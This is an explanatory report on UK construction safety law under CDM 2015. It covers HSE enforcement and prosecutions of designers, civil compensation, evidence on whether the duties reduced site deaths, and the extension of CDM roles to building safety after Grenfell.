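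Nisbet and Zhang tried to make the regulations easier to use with software. They labelled each part of the text by its logical role, such as a requirement or an exception, and selected the clauses that apply to a principal designer. They then grouped similar verbs, which reduced the duties to four activities: considering, specifying, communicating and sharing. For each activity, they suggested evidence that a principal designer could keep. For communicating, this evidence was confirmation that one person had sent a message and another had received it.

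A record of receipt would help with the beams by showing that the concrete contractor had never opened the engineer's warning. It would not show that the crew understood the warning or that the bracing was still there. Earlier work by Nisbet and colleagues (2024) came closer to conditions on site by comparing the regulations with site diaries and monitoring data to check compliance in real time. With such a system, a diary entry about removing a brace could prompt someone to ask whether the engineer had approved it, but only if somebody made the entry.

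CDM 2015 accepts electronic documents if people can retrieve them when needed and they are secure from loss or interference. A warehouse may stand for 50 years, much longer than most software remains in use, so its owners may have to convert a digital health and safety file several times before the demolition crew needs it. Separate legislation now requires a digital record for high-rise homes, but the owner of an ordinary warehouse can still keep the file on paper.

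## Prosecution, compensation and who is held to account

Suppose an HSE inspector visits the warehouse site and finds that someone removed the bracing before the concrete hardened. The inspector can give advice, serve a notice or start an investigation that may lead to court. An improvement notice requires a dutyholder to put right a breach of the law by a certain date. A prohibition notice stops an activity that carries a risk of serious injury, immediately if necessary. HSE brings its own prosecutions in England and Wales. In Scotland, inspectors report offences to the public prosecutor, the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service, according to HSE's *Enforcement in Great Britain* (2016).

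Notices are much more common than prosecutions. Across all industries, HSE served over 4,400 notices in 2024–25 and completed 246 prosecutions, 96% of them successful. The law firm DAC Beachcroft puts the previous year's notices at about 7,000, and says HSE reserved prosecution for the most serious cases, such as deaths, repeated breaches and persistent poor compliance. Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026) reports 250 prosecutions in the latest 12 months, with a lower conviction rate of 88%.

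*Construction companies prosecuted on safety failings* (Carey, 2025) describes a converted warehouse in Preston where the fire service inspected in May 2023 and ordered residents out of the finished flats. Building work was still going on, and an HSE inspector found no fire detection system and no way to raise the alarm. HSE served a prohibition notice to stop the work and an improvement notice requiring a fire management plan. When the inspector returned in June and November, the company, Glovers Court, had ignored both notices. In June 2025 magistrates fined it £165,000 for ignoring them and for breaching the duties of a principal designer and a principal contractor.

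### Offences without an injury

The Preston charges did not depend on a fire, because under the 1974 Act and most of CDM 2015 it is an offence to fail to control a risk, whether or not anyone is harmed. Gordons' *Construction client sentenced after the death of a worker on site* (2025) reports a case in which police found a worker's body on a site and believed he had died of natural causes. HSE investigated anyway and found unrelated failings, including a risk of falls. The client, an individual, received a 12-week suspended prison sentence.

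Prosecutors can choose between the specific duties in CDM 2015 and the general duties in sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act. They can also charge a director under section 37 if the company committed the offence with the director's consent or connivance, or through the director's neglect. The most serious charge against a company is corporate manslaughter, which requires a death and a gross breach of duty.

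Liability Risk and Insurance's *Defence of reasonable practicability* explains that, under sections 2 and 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the prosecution has to prove only that a state of affairs at work created a risk of injury. It does not have to identify exactly what the employer did wrong. Section 40 requires the defendant to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The same rule applies to the qualified duties in CDM 2015.

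In 1975 an MP asked the government to put this burden on the prosecution instead. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). His argument fits designers quite well. The architect of the warehouse knows which layouts the team considered and what each would have cost, while an inspector who arrives five years later does not. But the rule is hard on a small practice that thought carefully about a risk and kept no record. Judges disagreed about section 40 until December 2002, when the Court of Appeal kept the burden on the defendant in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*. That decision appears to have settled the matter, according to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*.

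### How a judge sets the fine

Courts in England and Wales follow a sentencing guideline for health and safety offences. Lucion's *Number of directors prosecuted by HSE trebles in a year*, which draws on an analysis by the law firm Clyde & Co, says the fine depends on the company's size, its culpability and the harm. Courts start their assessment of harm with what the breach could have caused.

The case of Martin-Baker, a manufacturer of ejection seats, shows how this works. An RAF pilot died in 2011, and the company later pleaded guilty under section 3(1), as Carr (2018), in *Sentencing Remarks of the Honourable Mrs Justice Carr DBE*, recorded. 2 Hare Court (2018), a set of barristers' chambers, describes her reasoning:

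1. The breach had lasted a long time, which can indicate high culpability, but she judged the company's culpability to be medium.
2. The breach risked death, which belongs to the most serious level of harm, level A.
3. Ministry of Defence estimates put the chance of an accidental ejection at once in 115 years. That was a low likelihood, which gave harm category 3 out of 4, where category 1 is the worst.
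4. The breach had exposed a significant number of pilots to the risk and was a significant cause of an actual death, so she raised the case to category 2.

The court then looks up the range of fines for a company of that turnover and adjusts the fine for factors such as a guilty plea. In Martin-Baker's case, the death moved the offence up one category, but the company would have been guilty even if no one had died.

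Fines depend heavily on turnover, so they are a poor guide to blame. In January 2026, HSE's *Director and company fined after failing to comply with enforcement notices* (2026) reported a £7,200 fine for a London builder that had ignored two prohibition notices and managed its work badly. A month earlier, HSE's *Construction company and roofing contractor fined thousands after worker sustained life-changing injuries* (2025) reported a £640,000 fine for a principal contractor that had failed to stop the use of untested lifting equipment.

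Fines under the general duties can be much larger. Crown Office Chambers' *Double fatality corporate manslaughter trial of a VLO* (2026) describes a company that supplied and installed nitrogen ducting at a factory. The ducting fell from the roof and leaked into a narrow alley, where two pest controllers died from lack of oxygen. On the third day of the trial, the prosecution agreed to drop the manslaughter charges in return for guilty pleas under section 3(1). The judge placed the company in the same starting categories as Martin-Baker, medium culpability and a low likelihood of level A harm, and fined it £2,475,000.

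### Who ends up in court

Wustemann counts more than 200 prosecutions under CDM 2015, with penalties of £16 million. The penalties have probably grown since, because that sum matches an earlier count by HASpod (2019), a safety support firm that updated its analysis of HSE's records in November 2023. HASpod listed 191 convictions and £16.3 million in fines. Sorting its list by regulation gives this breakdown:

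| Duties breached | Convictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Principal contractor (regulations 12 and 13) | 72 | 38% |
| Site conditions (Part 4) | 54 | 28% |
| Contractor (regulation 15) | 49 | 26% |
| Client (regulations 4 and 6) | 14 | 7% |
| Principal designer (regulation 11) | 1 | 0.5% |
| General duties, such as competence and cooperation (regulation 8) | 1 | 0.5% |
| Designer (regulation 9) | 0 | 0% |

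Wustemann quotes HASpod's shares as 37% for principal contractors and 25% for contractors. The small differences come from rounding and one conviction under regulation 12. Each entry is a breach, so one defendant can appear several times.

In eight years, no court had convicted anyone under the regulation that contains the designer's duty. In a thread started by steven1980 (2021) on the forum of IOSH, a professional body for safety practitioners, Peter Gotch counted about 300 convictions under the earlier 2007 regulations. Four were for breaches of the designer's duty, and another ten were for breaches by the safety coordinators of the time. Gotch advised against using the threat of prosecution to persuade project managers and surveyors.

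Clients appear in prosecutions more often, usually because they failed to arrange for the work to be managed safely. The RICS Construction Journal describes a developer, Thorndyke, that admitted this offence after a wall collapsed and killed a worker. Nobody had planned the demolition or included it in the construction phase plan.

A few principal designers have also been prosecuted since 2023, including one in the Glovers Court case. In another case, from October 2023, a slate fell from a hotel roof during renovation and injured a three-year-old child. British Safety Council's *CDM prosecutions* reports that courts convicted the client, the principal designer and the principal contractor, and fined them a total of £410,000.

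These counts leave out designers whom HSE prosecutes under the 1974 Act. One such designer was Space Productiv, which designed a new industrial racking system. Two men died while helping to test it in 2020, and Lincoln House Chambers' *Two Companies Fined Following Fatal Racking Collapse at Bingley Industrial Estate* reports that the company pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence. Gotch warned that such cases are hard to find because HSE's database rarely gives the reason for a prosecution.

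### Three cases against designers

#### Plant at the edge of a roof

A building in Bridgwater, Somerset, had nearly the same fault as the warehouse roof. Its air-conditioning plant stood on a platform at the edge of a flat roof, and the parapet was too low to stop a fall. In January 2005 David Cairns, who worked for an air-conditioning subcontractor, fell nine metres to his death.

The architects, Oxford Architects Partnership, pleaded guilty to breaching the designer's duty. *Contractor and architect hit with £195k death fine* (Prior, 2010) reports that the court fined them £120,000 plus £60,000 in costs, and fined the construction company £75,000 plus £68,000 in costs for failing to manage its subcontractors safely. HSE inspector Sue Adsett said that designers rarely faced charges but could be responsible "where bad design is an important contributory factor" in a death. She added that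 designers should treat harnesses as a last resort.

#### A timber extension to a care home

Paul Humphries Architects was principal designer for a large timber-framed extension to a care home. Unfinished timber frames burn easily, and 80 people were living next to this one. HSE inspected the site and found that a fire could spread into the home. The practice had not considered that risk when designing the work.

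Nobody was hurt, but the practice pleaded guilty to breaching regulations 11(1) and 11(3). The court fined it £20,000 and ordered it to pay £6,039 in costs, according to DAC Beachcroft's *HSE Shine The Spotlight On Principal Designers* (2019). Cedrec's *Principal contractor and principal designer fined following multiple failures at care home* reports that the principal contractor was fined £150,000 under the 1974 Act.

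#### The windows at the Corniche

The Corniche is a group of luxury residential towers beside the Thames in London. Its designers first planned for the penthouse windows to open inwards, but changed them to open outwards because they would have hit a ceiling recess that held wires and pipes, according to Dezeen's *Foster + Partners found not guilty over window fall death*. After the change, a window that came loose would fall onto a pedestrian area. HSE's *Two major companies sentenced over death of man killed by window* says nobody effectively assessed this risk, although each window relied on one restrictor held in by a single screw.

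In August 2017 a window blew off and nearly hit two workers. The developer, St James, reviewed the incident but did not follow up the main concerns effectively. It relied heavily on small signs reminding people to close the windows. On 2 October 2018 a second window, weighing 130 kilograms, fell about 90 metres and killed Mick Ferris, a coach driver on his break. The designers then changed the windows back to open inwards.

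HSE prosecuted four companies under section 3(1): St James, which was also the principal designer and principal contractor; Lindner Prater, the specialist that designed the windows; the architects Foster + Partners; and the engineering consultants Wintech. After a five-week trial in summer 2026, the jury convicted the first two and acquitted the others. The judge fined St James £1 million and Lindner Prater £300,000, and ordered each to pay £125,000 in costs.

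Foster + Partners had argued that its role covered only the visual aspects of the design. Juries do not give reasons, so the acquittal does not establish that an architect can avoid responsibility in this way. However, the HSE inspector advised after the trial that principal designers should establish exactly what service each designer is providing.

The choice of charge may also have mattered, because section 3, unlike regulation 9, does not list the groups it protects. Once a block of flats is complete, a pedestrian walking under a resident's window does not clearly belong to any of the groups in regulation 9.

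### Why there are so few cases

Passers-by can see bad site practice, but they can't see a decision that an engineer made two years earlier. HSE began one recent case after members of the public sent it photographs of people working on a London roof with no edge protection. DAC Beachcroft wrote in 2019 that HSE tended to investigate contractors first and might take many months to turn to the principal designer, by which time the contractors could be trying to direct HSE's attention elsewhere.

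Causation is another difficulty, more in practice than in law. HSE does not have to prove that a designer's breach caused an injury. But if it reserves prosecution for the most serious cases, many investigations will begin with an accident and work backwards. When a technician falls from a roof, the employer may have provided no harness, the owner may have ignored complaints and the architect may have left out a parapet. The architect's part is the furthest from the fall and often the hardest to prove. Prosecutors face an extreme version of this problem over the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats. After a nine-year police investigation, they were still weighing charges. Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* reports lawyers' view that the number of potential defendants and the complex chains of responsibility would make cases difficult.

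All of this gets worse with time. The Bridgwater case took more than five years from the death to the fine, and the Corniche case almost eight. Both accidents happened when the buildings were new, but if the warehouse's beams kill a demolition worker in 2076, the engineer will probably have died and the practice may have closed.

In its plan for 2019–20, HSE promised targeted inspections of principal designers, and DAC Beachcroft expected more scrutiny to follow. Yet HASpod's list, which runs to July 2023, contains no conviction under regulation 11 after May 2018.

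The numbers are more likely to be low because HSE rarely detects or pursues bad design than because designers nearly always comply. HSE's own research makes such compliance hard to believe, since about a third of respondents did not report that the principal designer had held design review meetings.

Fines after accidents are also a weak incentive. In the earlier example, the chance of a fatal fall from the warehouse roof was 0.0024 over 40 years. Even if every such death led to a £120,000 fine for the architect, the expected fine would be only £288, while the parapet would cost £12,000. If inspectors checked designs before anyone fell, one in ten designers who left out the parapet would have to be caught, convicted and fined £120,000 for the expected fine to equal the parapet's cost.

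This calculation leaves out legal costs, bad publicity and lost work. According to the British Safety Council's article, safety records increasingly matter when firms compete for contracts. The duty also gives a conscientious designer a strong argument when a client wants to save money. But a designer who ignores the duty has little reason to fear prosecution unless someone is seriously hurt, and perhaps little even then.

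### Compensation is a separate matter

A fine goes to the state, so it does not support an injured worker or a bereaved family. In 2016 a judge fined a company from an international visitor-attractions group after an accident injured several people. The judge said that the fine was not an attempt to value the injuries and that "compensation will be for the civil court" (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2016).

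Before October 2013, injured workers could often sue for the breach of a safety regulation itself. If the regulation imposed an absolute duty, they did not have to show that the employer had been careless. The Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 removed this right for new breaches, so CDM 2015 has never provided it. HSE's *The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 (Civil Liability) (Exceptions)* (2023) explains that ministers kept an exception for pregnant workers and new mothers. Government lawyers searched for court cases in which someone had relied on the exception and found none, perhaps because employers prefer to settle such claims.

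Most injured workers must now prove negligence. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury.

| | Prosecution | Negligence claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | HSE, in England and Wales | The injured person or their family |
| Is an injury necessary? | No | Yes |
| Who must prove what was reasonable? | The defendant, if the duty is qualified | The injured person |
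| What follows if it succeeds | A fine or, for an individual, possibly prison | Compensation |
| Does insurance pay? | Generally not for the fine | Usually |

A worker who steps on a nail sticking out of a piece of timber may lose a compensation claim if the contractor took reasonable care, even though the contractor has committed an offence under Part 4.

Something similar could happen with the parapet. Its cost was 2.5 times its benefit, and a criminal court might not consider that grossly disproportionate. A civil court that asks what a reasonably competent architect would have done could give the cost more weight. The regulations and any conviction would still be evidence in the technician's favour, but neither would guarantee that the claim succeeded.

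Across all industries, workers' claims against employers' liability insurance fell from just over 105,000 in 2013–14 to just under 44,000 in 2022–23, according to HSE's review. The 2013 Act may have contributed, but these figures cannot show by how much. HSE attributes the fall to wider reforms of the civil justice system, which followed a 2009 review of litigation costs.

### How firms divide the bill

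If several firms are liable for a technician's injury, the technician can recover the full amount from any of them without working out how much each contributed to the accident. That firm can then claim a contribution from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, and the court divides the cost as it considers fair.

Suppose the technician's damages are £500,000, and a court holds the employer 50% responsible, the building's owner 30% and the architect 20%. The employer can pay the technician in full and recover £150,000 from the owner and £100,000 from the architect. If the architect has no money or insurance, the other two must cover the architect's £100,000.

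Designers can bear a much larger share when the claim is about a defective building. Inside Housing's *German parent of defunct UK cladding firm to pay out* quotes a law firm's estimate that contributions of 67–80% are typical in claims against architects for design breaches. In the case it reports, the judge set a higher figure for a cladding company and its parent, but the parent had not defended the claim. These disputes usually concern repair costs, so the range may not apply to a claim over a fall from a roof.

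Contracts can change how firms share the cost. The client might require the builder to reimburse it for certain claims, or the architect might cap its liability to the client at £1 million. Neither term reduces what the technician can claim, because the technician did not sign either contract.

Insurers pay most of the compensation. The law requires nearly all employers to insure against claims by their workers, so the technician's employer is usually the easiest firm to claim against. Designers normally carry professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims made while the policy is running, no matter when the firm did the work. An architect who designed the roof in 2026 would need a policy in 2056 to cover a claim made that year. If the practice has closed without arranging further cover, the employer's insurer may have nobody to recover the architect's share from.

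## Whether the duties have made construction safer

CDM 2015 is based on the claim that decisions made before building starts contribute to many site accidents, so duties on clients and designers should prevent some of them. The preamble to the 1992 European directive put the share at more than half. That figure appears to go back to *From Drawing Board to Building Site* (1991), by the European Foundation for the Improvement of Living and Working Conditions, an EU research agency. The Foundation attributed about 60% of fatal construction accidents to decisions made before work began on site.

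The Foundation's figure was for deaths, but the preamble refers to accidents in general. Both figures also combine design with planning and organisation, so neither gives a share for design alone. They would include accidents caused by an impossible opening date as well as those caused by a fragile roof panel. The figures therefore support duties on clients and coordinators as much as on designers.

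### Studies of design's part in accidents

In *Linking Construction Fatalities to the Design for Construction Safety Concept* (2005), Behm reviewed 224 official investigation reports on construction deaths in the United States. He linked 42% of the deaths to design, counting a death if a permanent feature of the structure had contributed to it, if a known design suggestion would have reduced the risk, or if a change to the design or the design process could have prevented it. An expert panel later reviewed a sample of his cases and agreed with him on 71% of them, so deciding whether a death is linked to design depends heavily on judgement.

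Haslam and colleagues studied 100 construction accidents for HSE in a project led by Loughborough University (*Causal Factors in Construction Accidents*, 2003). They interviewed people involved in each accident and, where they could, traced its causes back to designers, suppliers and managers. They judged that a design change could have reduced the risk in up to half of them. They also found failures of risk management in 84% of the accidents, problems with workers or their team in 70%, with equipment in 56%, with the workplace in 49% and with materials in 27%.

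Those five figures add up to 286% because most accidents had several causes. If a technician fell from the warehouse roof, for example, a parapet would have prevented the fall, but so might a harness, or a supervisor who cancelled the visit because of high wind. A researcher who asked only about supervisors would also find that they could have prevented a large share of accidents. HSE's *Blackspot Construction* (1988), a study of 739 deaths between 1981 and 1985, took a similar approach and concluded that action by managers could have saved lives in 70% of cases.

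"Design could have prevented it" is therefore a much weaker claim than "design caused it". It is also weaker than "the designer broke the law", because researchers did not have to ask whether the safer design was reasonably practicable. The researchers already knew which danger had killed someone, but the designer had to choose among hundreds of possible dangers. This kind of study also does not show how often the same design feature did no harm, or whether the alternative would have created a new risk. For example, moving the ventilation plant to the ground puts technicians closer to passing lorries.

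The studies may also miss some of design's influence, because an investigator who concentrates on the site may never look at the drawings. Overall, they make it plausible that designers could prevent a substantial minority of deaths, but they cannot show that a legal duty makes designers do so. Ndekugri, Ankrah and Adaku write that people widely accept that preventing accidents through design is important, but that research on how CDM 2015 works in practice during the pre-construction phase has been patchy.

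### Deaths before and after the regulations

Far fewer construction workers die at work now than before the regulations. The 739 deaths in *Blackspot Construction* amount to about 148 a year. In 2000–01, the sixth year of the first regulations, more than 100 workers died. HSE's *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 (CDM 2015)* (2014), the official assessment of the current rules' costs and benefits, gives an average of 44 deaths a year between 2009–10 and 2013–14. HSE's industry bulletin *Construction* (2025) gives an average of 40 for the five years to March 2025. Clark's *Construction deaths halve in two years* reports 25 deaths in 2025–26, a rate of 1.23 per 100,000 workers.

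| Period | Deaths a year | Deaths per 100,000 workers | Version of the regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–85 | About 148 | Not calculated | None |
| 2000–01 | More than 100 | Nearly 6 | 1994 |
| 2009–10 to 2013–14 | 44 | About 2.1 | 2007 |
| 2020–21 to 2024–25 | 40 | About 2 | 2015 |
| 2025–26 | 25 | 1.23 | 2015 |

The two five-year rates are estimates, calculated as average deaths divided by a workforce of 2 to 2.1 million. The 2025–26 count is provisional, and HSE will not finalise it until July 2027, according to British Safety Council. Corrections are usually small. For example, HSE revised its 2023–24 count from 51 to 50.

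Work in general has also become safer. HSE's *126 workers died in work-related incidents in 2025/26* gives totals for all industries of 495 deaths in 1981, 217 in 2005–06 and 126 in 2025–26, a fall of about 75% since 1981. Construction deaths averaged 37 a year over the latest three years, also about 75% below the level of the early 1980s.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to construction, because part of the national fall came from people moving out of mines and factories into offices, while building still involves roofs, cranes and excavations. But deaths also fell a long way in industries that had no equivalent of the designer's duty, so construction's improvement cannot all be due to CDM. Construction's latest death rate, from an unusually good year, is still more than three times the average of 0.37 for all industries.

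#### Why the trend cannot isolate the regulations

The largest improvement in the table came between 2000–01 and 2009–10, when several other things changed. In 2001 the Deputy Prime Minister called the industry to a safety summit. HSE says larger firms made significant progress afterwards, arguably motivated less by regulation than by best practice. Separate regulations on work at height followed in 2005. The 2008 recession then reduced construction work, which may have eased time pressure and kept inexperienced workers off sites.

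Britain also changed its rules for reporting accidents in April 1996, a year after the first CDM regulations took effect, so comparisons of non-fatal injuries across that date are particularly unreliable.

The latest fall is just as hard to interpret. Deaths fell from 50 to 25 in two years while the regulations stayed the same. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop, although starting from an unusually bad year exaggerates it. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) uses five-year averages to compare industries because annual rates fluctuate.

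Even a worthwhile effect could be too small to see in these figures. Suppose that 40 construction workers would die each year without the designer's duty, and that better design could prevent 42% of those deaths. Suppose also that half of the necessary design changes are reasonably practicable, and that the duty leads designers to make a third of those. It would then save 40 × 0.42 × 0.5 × ⅓, or about 2.8 lives a year. All of these assumptions except Behm's 42% are illustrative.

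Random variation typically moves an annual total of 40 deaths by about six in either direction (√40 ≈ 6.3). Averaging ten years before the duty and ten years after it would help, but the difference between the two averages would still have a standard error of about 2.8 deaths a year. That is as large as the effect, so a statistician could easily miss a law that saved 28 lives in a decade.

The regulations were extended to householders in April 2015, so researchers could compare deaths on domestic and commercial jobs before and after the change. This probably wouldn't be a better test, because the change automatically passed most of the householder's duties to a builder who already had to work safely, and so may have altered little on site. There would also be even fewer deaths to compare.

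#### Injuries and ill health

Non-fatal injuries are more common than deaths, so their rate is less affected by chance. Wustemann reports that self-reported construction injuries fell from 3,080 to 2,500 per 100,000 workers between 2015 and 2025, a drop of almost a fifth. He considers it debatable how much of this is due to CDM 2015. Cuts to HSE's enforcement resources over the same period make the regulations' effect harder to judge. The regulations might have achieved more with better enforcement, or the improvement might have had little to do with them.

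Designers can also affect workers' long-term health, for example by specifying lighter blocks. Fatality figures don't capture this, so a regime that prevented many back injuries but few deaths would look like a failure if judged by them alone. HSE's *Construction statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025) estimates that, on average over three years, 79,000 construction workers had an illness caused or made worse by work. That is about 3.8% of construction workers, which is not statistically different from the 4.2% for all industries. Just over half of those who were ill had disorders of the muscles, joints or bones.

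#### Other countries

In 2026, HSE published a comparison of fatal injury rates in Great Britain and 35 other countries. It supports the view that Britain is one of the safest places to work, but Scaffmag's *Falls from height account for quarter of all work deaths, HSE says* reports HSE's warnings that the figures come from statistical models and should not be used to rank countries.

Construction figures from the rest of Europe would not provide a simple test either, because EU countries had to adopt the same directive. But HSE says the directive contains only implicit duties on designers, while Britain made them explicit, so in principle researchers could compare countries that went further than the directive with those that did not. They would need consistent accident figures, and would have to allow for differences in inspection, types of building work and the use of migrant or self-employed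 labour.

### What the official evaluations measured

Accident figures cannot show whether the duties have made construction safer, so the government has relied mainly on asking people in the industry. An interim evaluation of the first regulations, between 1996 and 1998, sought stakeholders' views on how firms were implementing them. The evaluation of the 2007 version was much larger. HSE started it earlier than usual because the government had promised Parliament in May 2007, a month after the rules took effect, that it would review them early.

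HSE's pilot study, *Evaluation of Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007*, found evidence that the regulations were meeting three of their objectives and partly meeting two others. Some respondents doubted that the regulations were reducing bureaucracy, bringing project teams together, improving communication or leading to better checks on competence.

The full evaluation, which HSE published in 2012, drew on a large survey of dutyholders and on evidence from HSE inspectors and an industry working group. According to HSE's summary, design, management and site practices improved between 2006 and 2010, and respondents rated the benefits of the regulations above their costs. The evaluation also found that industry practice strongly influenced how firms applied the law.

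These results count in favour of the regulations, but they describe how people worked and what they thought of the rules. An engineer may report better design meetings without knowing whether they prevented any accidents. It was also too early to judge some of the main benefits, because by 2010 few of the buildings designed under the 2007 rules would have needed major repairs and hardly any would have been demolished.

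#### The case for the 2015 rules

HSE expected CDM 2015 to produce a net benefit of £121 million over ten years. The benefits it priced were all savings to business: about £23 million a year from abolishing the CDM coordinator, £3 million from fewer notifications to HSE and £0.5 million from simpler rules for new firms to learn. HSE also expected the simpler rules to improve safety, particularly in small firms, but it did not estimate how many deaths or injuries they would prevent, so a later review could not check the safety benefit against a forecast.

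Counting opinions from the public consultation can also mislead, because more than 500 of the 1,427 responses came from CDM coordinators, whose role HSE was proposing to abolish. They had relevant experience but also a financial interest. Many respondents predicted that clients would keep hiring outsiders to coordinate safety, which would make the savings smaller than HSE had estimated. HSE adjusted its estimates after further discussions with the industry.

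The prediction was at least partly right. Three years after the change, ICE observed in a review that clients were commonly hiring a "Client CDM Advisor", a role the regulations do not recognise. In an early survey reported by Construction Management, practitioners repeatedly complained that fees and costs had risen without any increase in safety.

In that survey, 46% of respondents rated compliance with CDM 2015 as good or excellent, compared with 53% for the 2007 rules. The gap was wider among members of the Association for Project Safety, a professional body for construction safety specialists, at 43% against 56%. These results are better evidence that the transition was unpopular than that safety declined, because respondents were comparing a system they were still learning with their memory of one they knew well. The 2015 reform had also disrupted many safety specialists' work.

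#### Two reviews of CDM 2015

Regulation 39 requires the government to review CDM 2015 from time to time. HSE's *Post Implementation Reviews (PIR)* (2024) explains that such a review assesses whether a regulation has achieved its original objectives, whether those objectives are still valid, whether regulation is still the best option and whether it could cost businesses less. The evidence can include stakeholders' experiences and any data they hold.

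According to HSE, the first review of CDM 2015, signed off on 1 October 2019 and published in September 2020, recommended keeping the regulations. In the second, published in 2026, HSE concluded that they were still meeting their overall objectives and that CDM 2015 "remains fit for purpose". Construction Management reports that HSE also found simpler guidance had moderately improved compliance.

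Gooding describes the second review as finding "measurable improvements" in coordination, but gives no measurements. His list of problems with principal designers, clients and documents comes largely from what stakeholders told HSE. People who work with the regulations every day are well placed to report late appointments and useless paperwork, but their accounts are weak evidence of whether the regulations reduced deaths, because nobody can observe the accidents that would have happened under different rules.

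CDM 2015 could be "fit for purpose" without having a clear effect on accidents, because improving safety was only one of HSE's aims. The others included correcting faults in the 2007 rules, making the law easier for small firms and following the directive more closely. HSE was also reviewing rules that it had developed and enforces, which is normal for such reviews but gives it some reason to prefer a favourable answer.

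Evans points out that construction's death rate remains well above the average after decades of regulation. She asks whether the fault lies in the law or in firms' failure to follow it. Reviews based on opinion cannot easily tell which, since a good duty that few people follow could produce the same number of accidents as a useless one that everyone follows.

The Chartered Institute of Building's survey, which CIOB (2026) announced on 8 April, stayed open until 30 April. Construction Management (2026) reported that Ben Powell, who chairs the institute's safety panel, questioned how effective the regulations could be "when we still see so many incidents involving falls from height". Continuing falls show that the problem is unsolved, but not that the regulations have failed, because there might have been more falls without them. A survey about how people interpret and apply CDM 2015 could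 help to explain poor compliance, but would not show whether the regulations have prevented falls.

### Paperwork without safety

The structural engineer Alasdair Beal argued in *CDM Regulations: 12 Years of Pain but Little Gain* (*Civil Engineering*, 2007) that the regulations had burdened the industry with paperwork and cost without noticeably improving safety. If he was right, the money and engineers' time would have been better spent on, for example, safer scaffolding or more site inspections.

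Official evidence supports the part of his argument about paperwork. One aim of the 2007 rules was to "bear down on bureaucracy", in the words of HSENI, Northern Ireland's safety regulator. Yet HSE concluded that the rules' most significant shortcoming was that they failed to stop firms from responding bureaucratically. Designers produced unnecessary documents, or others asked them to. Detailed rules on competence had encouraged many commercial vetting schemes, which small contractors saw as a barrier to getting work. HSE thought card schemes for individual workers arguably added significant cost, often with little benefit.

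CDM 2015 was meant to correct this, but three years later ICE found little evidence that paperwork had decreased, and the complaint came up again in HSE's 2026 review.

Defenders reply that the regulations require very little of this paperwork, and they blame insurers, consultants and cautious clients for the rest. Evans writes that legal compliance was never intended to mean producing documents. Defenders are right about the text of the law, but the paperwork has persisted through two rewrites of the regulations, so it is no longer reasonable to treat it as an accident. Firms also have a strong reason to keep records because section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the burden of proof on them, and short guidance cannot change that.

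A second reply is that people who use the regulations think they are worth having. Respondents to the 2012 evaluation rated the regulations' benefits above their costs, and the 2014 consultation found strong industry support for keeping explicit duties on designers. CIC gives examples of professional institutions using the 2015 rules to improve how project teams manage risk, though the institutions are describing their own work, so their account deserves somewhat less weight. But contractors and clients also supported the overall aims of the 2015 reform, and they would have had good reason to object if they thought the whole regime wasted money.

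Beal's argument about safety is harder to assess. Accident figures do not show a benefit from CDM, but they are too noisy to rule out a modest one. Preventing three deaths a year would be worth about £6.8 million annually at HSE's current value of a prevented death, before counting injuries and illness. Whether that justified the cost would depend on how much extra firms spent because of CDM, and none of the official evaluations appears to have established this.

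The paperwork and the deaths also occur largely on different projects. HSE estimated that 60–70% of construction deaths occurred on smaller projects, and described a "two-tier industry" in which large firms had improved much more than small sites. ICE reported little or no compliance at the lower end of the market. A large contractor may therefore write a 40-page plan for a site that is already well run, while a small builder sends someone onto a fragile roof without having considered the regulations. Cutting the large contractor's paperwork would save money but would not make the small builder's workers safer.

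## How the same roles were extended to building safety after Grenfell

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through combustible panels and insulation that contractors had fitted during a recent refurbishment. The refurbishment was construction work, so the CDM regulations applied and protected the people who fitted the panels. But the designer's duty under those regulations does not cover people who simply live in a finished home.

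Residents depended instead on the building regulations, a separate body of law that sets standards for matters such as fire safety, structure and ventilation. After the fire, ministers wrote the CDM roles into that law, which gives some evidence of whether duties developed mainly to protect workers can also deal with a different kind of harm.

### How each firm relied on another

A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick published its final report in September 2024. It found that everyone who helped choose the materials for the outer walls thought someone else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe.

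The client, the tenant management organisation that ran the council's housing, took too little care in choosing an architect and gave too little attention to fire safety. The architects, Studio E, argued that their role was to guide the building's appearance and that others were responsible for fire safety, as Dezeen reported. The inquiry found that a reasonably competent architect would have recognised the danger of the panels and warned the client. Exova, the fire engineers, wrote an outline strategy that left the analysis of the outer walls to a later version, which they never produced.

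The main contractor, Rydon, did not make sure its subcontractors and consultants understood who was responsible for what. Harley, the cladding subcontractor, thought the other firms, and ultimately the council's building control officers, would ensure the design was safe, but the officers did not check it properly either.

Arconic, which made the panels, maintained that a wall's designers had to decide whether its product was suitable. CDM 2015 similarly puts the designer's duty for catalogue products on whoever selects them. But the inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed how dangerous the panels were, and that the insulation manufacturers had also misled buyers. A duty to choose products carefully offers little protection if the manufacturer hides what the buyer needs to know.

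Firms on any project have to rely on one another, because an architect, for example, cannot redo all of the structural engineer's calculations. At Grenfell, each firm relied on the others to establish that the external wall was safe, and none of them did.

### Why Hackitt chose the construction roles

In 2017, without waiting for the inquiry, the government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired HSE, to review the building regulations and fire safety. In *Building a Safer Future*, Hackitt (2018) found that the regulations generally placed responsibility on the person carrying out the work. On a large project with several layers of subcontractors, it was hard to tell who that was.

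CDM 2015 already named the people who control a project's budget, design and construction. Hackitt thought the same people were best placed to control fire and structural risks, and that using the same titles would avoid confusion. She also believed that the clearer responsibilities under CDM had helped to change the culture of construction sites, "with a parallel reduction in construction deaths and injuries".

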